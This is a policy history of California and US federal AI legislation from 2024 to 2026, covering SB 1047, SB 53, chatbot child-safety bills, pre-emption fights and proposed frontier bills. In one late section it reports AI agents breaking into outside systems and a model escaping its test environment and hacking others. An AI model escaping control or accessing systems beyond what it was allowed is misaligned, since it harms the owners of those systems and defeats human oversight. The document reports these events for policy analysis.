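| 1–3 | He is returning the bill, which would require safeguards against catastrophic harm and create a board | Description |
| 4–6 | California has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies because of its universities, workforce and free thinking, and he takes his duty to regulate them seriously | Innovation, as background |
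| 7–8 | The legislature has sent him thoughtful bills on current risks, based on accountability, fairness and transparency | Near-term harm |
| 9–12 | SB 1047 drew attention to AI's threats. The main question is whether to regulate models by cost and computation or by actual risk, while capabilities and safety methods both change quickly | Choice of threshold |
| 13 | Covering only the largest, most expensive models could give people a false sense of security | Choice of threshold |
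| 14 | Smaller models may be just as dangerous, and the bill may curtail useful innovation | Threshold and innovation |
| 15–16 | Rules for a young technology must be adaptable and balanced | Adaptability |
| 17–19 | The bill ignores whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. It applies strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, so it is not the best protection | Deployment |
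| 20–23 | California cannot wait for a catastrophe and will not abandon its responsibility. It needs safety protocols, guardrails and enforceable penalties | Agreement with Wiener |
| 24–25 | The rules must reflect evidence about where AI is heading, and must keep pace with it | Evidence |
| 26–27 | There is a problem, and California may need to act alone, but only on the basis of science | Agreement, with a condition |
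| 28–31 | Federal and state experts are studying the risks, and such work has led to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he has just signed | Evidence and near-term harm |
| 32–34 | He will work with others on a law that stops actual threats without needlessly holding AI back, but he cannot sign this one | Innovation |

Only sentences 17 to 19 are about deployment in risky settings, though they contain Newsom's most specific criticism. He explicitly mentions innovation in about four sentences, mostly in passing. He mentions the cost of training a model, which he considered a poor measure of danger, but not the cost of complying with the bill.

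Newsom's deployment argument has the same weakness as the EU's list of high-risk uses. Judging risk by where a system is deployed works for hiring software but not for a general chatbot, which could help someone make a biological weapon in an ordinary conversation. Newsom applied a test designed for everyday harms to a bill about catastrophic risk. His point about small models also weakens the case for the veto, since the obvious remedy would be a bill that covers more models.

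### The working-group report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to recommend a better approach. Li, a computer scientist, had vocally opposed the bill, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group's final report, in June 2025, described growing evidence for some severe risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, rather than defending the veto by advising the state to wait for more evidence.

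Its principle was "trust but verify". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), which quotes the report at length, identifies four main recommendations:

- developers should disclose the risks of their models and what they do about them;
- they should publish the results of tests they carry out before release;
- they should have to report serious incidents, while users could report them voluntarily;
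- whistleblowers should have protection even when the danger they reveal breaks no law.

The report used historical case studies as well as technical research. One case study covered the tobacco industry, whose companies knew far more about the harm from smoking than they told the public. Like the senators' comparison with social media, this analogy is about how companies treat inconvenient research, and it does not depend on the products being alike. SB 53's findings include a similar idea, that the public should have access to what AI companies learn from their internal research.

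Incident reporting also came from older industries, and the report called it "adverse event reporting", the term used for side effects of medicines. Regulators collect reports of many small failures, hoping to spot a pattern before something worse happens, as NHTSA does with crashes involving driver-assistance systems. In principle, one system could collect reports of both everyday harms and warning signs of catastrophe. California adopted incident reporting for frontier models, but defined incidents so narrowly that most everyday harms don't count.

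### Two laws and another veto

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. He signed SB 243 on 13 October. The table compares the final texts of the two laws, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

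| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No minimum. The law addresses self-harm, sexual content for minors and people mistaking a chatbot for a human |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
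| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Maintain and publish a suicide-prevention protocol, tell known minors they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

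SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. If 60 people killed themselves over a year because a chatbot encouraged them to, the law would probably not treat their deaths as a catastrophe, because they did not come from a single incident. But a company would have to report one death caused by losing control of a frontier model.

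AB 1064 was much stricter about chatbots than SB 243. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that had analysed SB 1047, wrote the bill. Her original version also covered social scoring and facial recognition, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The final version, summarised in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if they could foresee it, for example, encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from seeking help, holding sexual conversations or putting flattery ahead of facts or safety.

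Opponents argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this standard, so companies would have to exclude all minors. Newsom agreed that the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use, and he wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely. The objection has some merit because language models fail unpredictably, and developers would struggle to show that a harmful answer was unforeseeable. But campaigners wanted the rule because of that same unpredictability. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Bauer-Kahan planned to reintroduce the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025).

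### Who supported whose bill

No child-safety group was among the registered supporters of SB 1047 in June 2024. By September 2025, the California Senate Rules Committee listed Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego as supporters of SB 53. It also listed the Future of Life Institute, the Existential Risk Observatory, California's main labour federation and Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to SB 1047.

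Common Sense Media was backing a catastrophic-risk bill while sponsoring its own bill on children's chatbots, which is good evidence of a coalition. It is weaker evidence that supporters linked the two dangers in their arguments. The sponsors' letter for SB 53 was about the working-group report and severe risks, the supporters' letter for AB 1064 was about harm to children, and neither used one danger to argue for action on the other.

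There is less evidence that catastrophic-risk groups supported bills on everyday harms in return. Tech Policy Press credits the campaign for AB 1064 to children's safety advocates and groups seeking tighter regulation of technology, a description that could include some catastrophic-risk groups. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) had campaigned on both everyday harms and catastrophic risk since 2023, but it sponsored the two frontier bills.

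The bills also shared opponents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, then led the coalition against AB 1064. For this trade group at least, basing a strict bill on documented harms instead of hypothetical ones was not enough to make it acceptable.

### Three explanations for the different outcome

Newsom may have signed SB 53 because California had separated catastrophic risk from near-term harm, because the new bill required less of developers, or because chatbot deaths had changed the politics of AI.

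Separating the bills does not explain the change, because SB 1047 was already a separate bill and the legislature had sent Newsom other bills on present harms in 2024. Separate bills may have made his vetoes easier. He pointed to the bills on known risks that he had just signed when he vetoed SB 1047, and to SB 243 when he vetoed AB 1064. Combining the measures would have prevented him from signing some and vetoing others, although he might then have vetoed everything.

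SB 53's weaker duties fit the evidence much better. The bill dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the new board. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed compulsory audits from 2030, but the final law left them out. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue. The bill's sponsors argued that it required little that large companies weren't already doing voluntarily, and *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, called it a "weaker sequel".

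SB 53 also still selects models by the computation used in training, regardless of where people use them, which was the feature Newsom had criticised most specifically. Chamber of Progress repeated this objection in 2025 and asked for a threshold based on capabilities and uses. Newsom signed the bill anyway, so his concern about deployment cannot have been decisive by itself.

All four decisions follow the same pattern:

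| | Company must keep an unsafe product off the market | Company must mainly adopt procedures and disclose them |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047: vetoed | SB 53: signed |
| Near-term harm | AB 1064: vetoed | SB 243: signed |

In every case, a bill's outcome can be predicted from how strict it was but not from the kind of danger it addressed. SB 243 itself became less strict as it moved through the Legislature. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use.

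Four bills are too few to prove the point, especially since strict bills also attract the heaviest lobbying. SB 53 also had the advantage of following advice from experts Newsom had chosen. That may have mattered a great deal, but SB 243 became law without a similar panel.

Legislative votes suggest that the governor was the main obstacle in 2024. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. SB 53 passed the Assembly with less opposition but no more support, by 45 to 7 in a count taken before the roll call was available. The Senate had earlier voted 37 to 0 for SB 53, but that vote is little evidence of support for the bill's main duties, because the Assembly later added the requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

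The chatbot deaths help explain SB 243. Newsom cited "disturbing instances" of dangerous conversations as his reason for signing it, and the case of Sewell Setzer III became widely known only after the SB 1047 veto. The deaths' effect on SB 53 is harder to see. Wiener introduced that bill in January 2025, and the Senate analysis justifies it with the working-group report and never mentions a chatbot death. The deaths may have made Newsom more willing to sign any AI law. But if they had overcome his resistance to strict rules, AB 1064 should have benefited most, since its supporters relied directly on the deaths to argue for it.

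### What enforcement shows so far

Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026, but official reporting on how they work starts in January 2027. From then, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Outsiders can read companies' safety frameworks and any lawsuits, but they cannot check how many incidents companies have reported, because the original reports are exempt from California's public records law. A lack of public penalties would not show that companies had complied.

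The published frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 changed anything, because the largest developers had frameworks before the law required them. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed a release or added a safeguard to avoid breaking its own framework.

Starting in July 2027, *SB 243* requires chatbot operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise could mean either that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting it. An earlier version of the bill would also have made operators count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The state would have learned more about the product from that count, but the final law does not require it.

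## The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

Three months before Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the US Senate dropped a plan that could have stopped California from enforcing it for years. The plan began as a clause in a large tax and immigration bill, which the House of Representatives passed by 215 votes to 214 in May 2025. The clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

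Supporters of the clause wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. States and localities had enacted or were considering about 1,000 AI bills, and a company selling nationwide might have to follow many of them. But the clause contained no national rules to replace the state and local ones.

### An alliance created by the ban

The term "automated decision systems" is broad enough to cover software that sets rents, dials telephone numbers or chooses which videos a child sees. The clause therefore threatened laws that unrelated groups had won separately. The table draws on two pages from Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* and *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

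| Opponents of the ban | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|
| Child-safety groups, such as Common Sense Media | Limits on chatbots and on addictive social media algorithms |
| Artists and writers, such as the Writers Guild of America East | Protection against AI copies of a person's voice or face |
| State attorneys general | Laws they enforce, and possibly lawsuits they had already filed |
| Road-safety groups and unions | State rules on self-driving cars and on automation at work |
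| Groups worried about catastrophic risk | The chance to pass state laws on frontier models, which no state yet had |

Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states, half Republicans and half Democrats, sent their own letter. Two weeks later, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington appeared at a press briefing with their states' attorneys general (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, 2025). All of them wanted Congress to delete the clause, so they did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain.

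### How often catastrophe came up

Opponents hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in the public record of the Senate fight. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts gave a long speech against the ban on 3 June, which appears in the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). His examples were weight-loss advertisements aimed at teenage girls, algorithms that deny medical care to the elderly, and biased hiring software. Like the senators at the 2023 hearings, he compared AI with social media. (The printed text attributes the speech to another senator, Jeff Merkley, but the Office of Edward J. Markey's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025) confirms that it was Markey's.)

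Cantwell's staff collected 13 statements against a later version of the ban. Five mention children or young people, two mention self-driving cars, and none mentions extinction, weapons or loss of control. In her own statement, Cantwell used the word "catastrophic" once, to describe what the deal would mean for consumers.

Even groups that work on catastrophic risk relied on other arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, campaigns on both frontier models and consumer protection. Its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) objected that the ban could override many kinds of public-interest law without offering a federal alternative.

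These documents are only part of the campaign, and lobbyists may have raised catastrophic risk in private. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also opposed the ten-year ban in *The New York Times* that June, partly because AI was changing too fast to foresee what rules it would need. But the senators who led the fight evidently thought protecting children and artists was the stronger argument. The groups had formed a coalition without making a linked argument, as supporters of SB 53 would do in California.

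Arguments about near-term harm still helped people worried about catastrophe. Opponents of the ban kept open the possibility of state laws on frontier models by defending laws on robocalls and children's safety. An obvious way to revive the ban was to divide its opponents by exempting the popular laws and overriding the rest.

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband and AI funding. A state that took a share would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, raised concerns, and Cruz revised the text. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued that the revised text still put the whole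 $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk.

At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a new version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), that cut the ban from ten years to five. Under its main exception, states could enforce AI requirements that came from a "generally applicable" law, meaning one that does not single out AI. The amendment's examples included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the law also had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

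A court would therefore have had to decide whether a law was generally applicable and then whether its burden on AI was acceptable. The table applies this test to four kinds of law.

| State law | Generally applicable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on child sexual abuse material, however people make it | Yes | Survives if the burden on AI is acceptable |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices and likenesses | Arguable | Uncertain, although the sponsors meant to save it |
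| A proposed New York rule that chatbots give suicide-hotline information | No, because it covers only chatbots | Probably unenforceable |
| A law like SB 53 on the safety plans of frontier developers | No | Unenforceable |

The amendment at least named child safety and artists' rights, but it offered nothing to people who wanted state rules for frontier models. If it had become law and California had taken the money, the state could not have enforced SB 53 until mid-2030.

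Blackburn initially accepted the deal. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, she said she was pleased that it would exempt laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". Cruz told the Senate that President Trump had called the deal terrific.

Most of the people the exception was meant to satisfy rejected it. A coalition of more than 130 children's safety and consumer protection organisations pointed out that laws written in response to new AI products burden AI "by design", and so could fail the burden test. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had drafted the language without consulting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought even the ELVIS Act might not survive. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt.

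The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the compromise but inadvertently supported part of this criticism. Its article *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* explained that the exceptions clarified "what was already true", because the ban had never covered generally applicable laws. The consumer group Public Citizen, in a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee website, called the exceptions "meaningless". The two groups disagreed about whether the existing protection was adequate, but neither thought Blackburn had won much new protection for children.

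### What the 99 votes meant

Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June, the day after it became public. Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's motion to delete the whole section, but she asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the section, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

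The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked pre-emption. Cruz had given up by then and was among the 99. He told colleagues that the compromise would have "passed easily" a few hours earlier. He had reason to exaggerate, and nobody tested his claim with a vote, but Blackburn's change of mind clearly mattered more than most of the votes that followed.

Marsha Blackburn explained that the ban could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Office of Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). She would not block state laws until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. She was therefore willing to let federal laws replace state ones, and she did not ask for rules on frontier models.

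This also limits what the episode shows about loyalty within the coalition. Child-safety groups rejected an exception written partly for them because they thought it would not work. In the statements in Cantwell's collection, none of these groups objected that the deal would abandon people worried about catastrophe. An exception that reliably protected children's laws would have tested their loyalty much more.

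### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Trump asked Congress to put pre-emption in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In a letter published by their national association, 36 attorneys general opposed the move, citing scams, deepfakes and harm to children and the elderly (NAAG, 2025). They also worried about chatbots' "delusional" outputs, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

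By then SB 53 was also at stake, and California's attorney general signed the letter, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). But the main harms reported from the letter were still everyday ones. The defence bill text that Congress released in early December omitted pre-emption.

Trump then signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

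The order's child-safety exception applied only to the proposed federal law, not to the task force's lawsuits. A state law on children's chatbots might therefore escape pre-emption by Congress and still face a challenge from the Justice Department. State laws on frontier AI had no exception from either the proposed law or the lawsuits.

On 17 December, Markey and ten colleagues introduced a bill to stop the administration from implementing the order, according to the Office of Edward J. Markey's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump’s Executive Order* (2025). Eleven sponsors are far fewer than 99 votes, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a senator can support a bill without sponsoring it and few Republicans want to vote against their own president. The coalition's task had also changed. To stop pre-emption in Congress, it had only needed a provision to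 be left out of a bill, but to overturn the order it needed Congress to pass a law.

The order did not stop states from legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. By that summer, New York and Illinois had passed frontier-safety laws of their own.

### An offer to the other partner

Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Trump's side would need Democratic votes to override state laws. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt to win those votes by releasing a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan, who had previously favoured stronger oversight of AI, wrote that she supported the draft because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic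 had announced in April.

The draft would have met many demands of people worried about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and hire independent auditors. A federal centre for AI standards would have received $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. In return, the draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would have exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

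This reversed the Blackburn-Cruz offer. Groups worried about catastrophe would get federal rules in place of the state ones, while child-safety groups might lose state laws and get nothing in return. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, explained the danger in Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*. His argument runs as follows:

1. The draft defines "development" to include training a model, adjusting it afterwards and deciding whether it is safe to release.
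2. Many state laws on children's chatbots apply to the company that operates the chatbot, so on paper they regulate its use.
3. In practice, the operator may be able to comply only by changing how the model is trained.
4. Courts interpreting similar federal laws have looked at what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.
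5. A court might therefore treat a chatbot law as a rule about development and override it.

Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. He was less sure it would override chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

Child-safety advocates opposed the draft. So did many people worried about catastrophic risk, although it contained much of what they wanted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected its pre-emption clause. According to ArcaMax, he argued that states had already done far more on "child safety and consumer protections" than the draft would.

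Steinhauser's statement is the best evidence that the coalition was more than a temporary convenience, because he defended laws that protect other groups' interests while rejecting a bill that served his own. But safety groups also had selfish reasons to object. Bullock worried more about losing the stronger frontier laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029 than about losing existing ones. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still thought it would do more harm than good.

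Bullock also described the deal that could divide the coalition. If the draft overrode only state frontier-safety laws and replaced them with federal ones, he expected most of the AI safety community to support it or stay neutral, along with child-safety groups and other opponents. Each group would either keep its state laws or get something in exchange.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan moved towards that deal on 23 July, when they and four co-sponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the draft's rules for frontier models and narrowed its pre-emption. Less than a week later, *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, collected ten statements praising the bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored California's two frontier bills, considered it meaningfully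 better than the draft but thought important issues remained. A group that promotes independent audits of AI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Trahan's office described the supporters as a broad coalition, but most of them worked on AI policy or safety. None of the ten statements mentions children, artists or workers. The statements do show that some people concerned with catastrophic risk were now willing to accept limited pre-emption in return for federal rules. Because a sponsor's press release leaves out critics, it can't be used to judge how many child-safety groups still opposed the bill.

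### Blocking a law and writing one

Members of a coalition can work together to block a bill for different reasons, as long as they all think it is worse than current law. To pass a law, they must all prefer the same text to current law, and any clause added for one group can lose the support of another.

This explains much of the record between 2025 and 2026. The ten-year ban offered its opponents nothing, and they stayed united. Blackburn-Cruz offered them an exception they did not trust, and it won over only Blackburn, briefly. The Obernolte-Trahan draft offered real benefits to people worried about catastrophe, who began to disagree about whether those benefits justified what they would have to give up. When the FRONTIER Act reduced what they would have to give up, some of them moved from opposition to qualified support.

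Bills on children's safety fit the same pattern, even though the parties agreed that children need protection and catastrophic risk was not in dispute. A House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen of these bills in December 2025, and many of the narrower ones had support from both parties. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the broader ones, including the Kids Online Safety Act, divided Republicans from Democrats, partly over whether federal rules should override state laws.

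But Congress's usual reluctance to pass technology laws may explain the coalition's victories better than the alliance does. Pre-emption had to pass both chambers and meet the Senate's budget rules, so opponents needed to block it at only one of these steps. However, the 2025 ban got unusually far. It had passed the House, and the bill it was attached to became law three days after the Senate removed the ban, so reluctance alone would probably not have stopped it.

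### Pre-emption in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that none of the three major proposals on frontier models, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. These proposals are a large retreat from the ten-year ban.

The dispute over the executive order also continued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

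*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written after the November elections, said that many incoming members wanted strict regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who preferred light regulation. Trump could therefore veto a strict federal bill that left state laws in place, while opponents in Congress could block a weak bill that overrode state laws. If neither side compromised, the states would remain the main regulators of children's chatbots and frontier models.

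## Congress in the autumn of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people who warned of an AI catastrophe relied mainly on forecasts, while campaigners against unsafe cars and chatbots could point to victims. Then AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, began breaking into outside computer systems. In the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems.

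In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported.

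Advocates could now cite recent events as evidence of catastrophic risk. In one respect these were better evidence than car crashes, in which no software evades its operators' control. A model that breaks out of a test does on a small scale what the warnings describe, and it also causes near-term harm because someone has to repair the hacked system. An advocate who cites the incident does not have to argue that two different failures share a cause.

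Arguing from a break-in to mass death still requires an inference. An agent may break into a server to finish a task somebody gave it, which is alarming but differs from seeking power for itself. Outsiders also rely heavily on the companies' own accounts, and an investigation can quickly change the apparent cause, as it did in the Houston-area Tesla crash.

Members of Congress cited the incidents anyway. On 13 September, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called rogue agents "harbingers" of the technology's threats in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He added that Congress had failed on social media and could not fail again. Senators had drawn the same lesson about delay in 2023, but Schiff had evidence that they had not had then.

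Two other senators had changed their emphasis. John Kennedy, who told witnesses in 2024 that he often didn't understand them, was preparing a bill to require an AI "kill switch", according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Maria Cantwell had opposed the 2025 moratorium mainly by talking about children, consumers and artists, but in October she released a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

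### The letter of 16 September

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The letter, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), states that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". It makes three demands:

1. The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
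2. Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models and the way companies develop them.
3. Federal law should set a minimum, and states should remain free to go further.

The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, all of which had campaigned on catastrophic risk for years. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. During the moratorium fight, child-safety and catastrophic-risk groups had opposed the same clause for different reasons, but now they were endorsing the same statement about the danger.

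The letter also makes a short linked argument. It says that companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and it concludes that these firms cannot set their own safety rules. Because the argument is about how companies behave, it does not require anyone to believe that a chatbot that harms a teenager resembles a model that escapes.

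The signatories mention children only near the end, where they list "additional child chatbot safety requirements" among other measures that deserve attention. They call their three demands the minimum for a framework on frontier risks, and a senator could meet all three without passing any rule about chatbots and children.

The catastrophic-risk groups gained the most from this arrangement. Consumer Reports tests ordinary products, and the Institute for Family Studies has links with conservatives who might distrust a technology campaign. Their names on the letter would make it harder for a senator to dismiss extinction as something only AI researchers worry about.

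The demand about state law was probably the most valuable part for child-safety and consumer groups, because many of the rules they had won, including California's on companion chatbots, are state rules. By signing, the frontier groups publicly opposed a deal in which Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The demand for independent evaluation could also set a useful precedent, since Common Sense Media had complained that every AI company sets its own safety standards for children.

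The frontier groups gave up little by saying that chatbot rules deserved attention. But they had seldom backed California bills on everyday harms, so the statement was a small step towards reciprocating Common Sense Media's support for SB 53.

A critic of linking could read the same letter as evidence of distraction, because children's advocates signed it even though it put children's chatbots last. To show a loss, the critic would need evidence that these groups then spent less time on chatbot bills, or that senators used the letter as an excuse to postpone those bills. Signing a joint letter takes little time, and this one ranked priorities for a frontier framework, not for everything the signatories wanted.

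The groups had disagreed on some points before they signed. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, opposed the draft that became the FRONTIER Act but endorsed the bill in July, after its sponsors limited pre-emption to the catastrophic risks it covered and left state powers over child safety and privacy intact, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. ARI was less satisfied, warning that loose drafting might still let the bill override state laws protecting patients and consumers. It also objected that the override would begin at once, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. Both organisations signed in September, when they could ask for a floor without accepting any particular bill.

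### Three frontier bills

By early December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares the proposals' main provisions, using that analysis and the sponsors' statements.

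| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Present harm | Mostly left to other laws, including state laws | Mostly left to other bills, including Schiff's own on children's chatbots | Reached indirectly, through liability |
| Catastrophe | Independent organisations check models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations check it | Government evaluators work inside companies, and models must meet official standards |
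| Liability | Trahan has a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act | Hashim and colleagues mention no special rules | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest on catastrophic risk. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which matters because a model can escape from a laboratory without being released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also make a developer set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources it uses to build them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

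These limits are some of the best evidence in this history that a warning influenced a bill. They closely match what AI employees requested in July, and ordinary product-safety law has nothing similar. George Whitesides's office says another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds to the employees' statement. Beyer said when announcing the SAFE AI outline that recent incidents and experts' warnings showed how urgent the task was, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But the employees' warning was about catastrophic risk, so its apparent influence does not show that linking that risk to everyday harm had any extra effect.

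The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering both dangers in its liability rule. A developer could owe damages whether an agent broke into a shop's accounts or shut down a power station. But the rule covers harm to third parties, which usually means people other than the company and its customer. It would suit bystanders injured by somebody else's AI, like the couple in Key Largo, better than a teenager harmed by a chatbot he was using himself. His family might have to rely on state law, or on the AI LEAD Act if it passed.

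Trahan split these subjects differently. Her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October). Because it is separate from the FRONTIER Act, a member can support audits of frontier models while opposing more lawsuits. Congress could also create a federal system of audits without making it easier for injured people to recover their losses.

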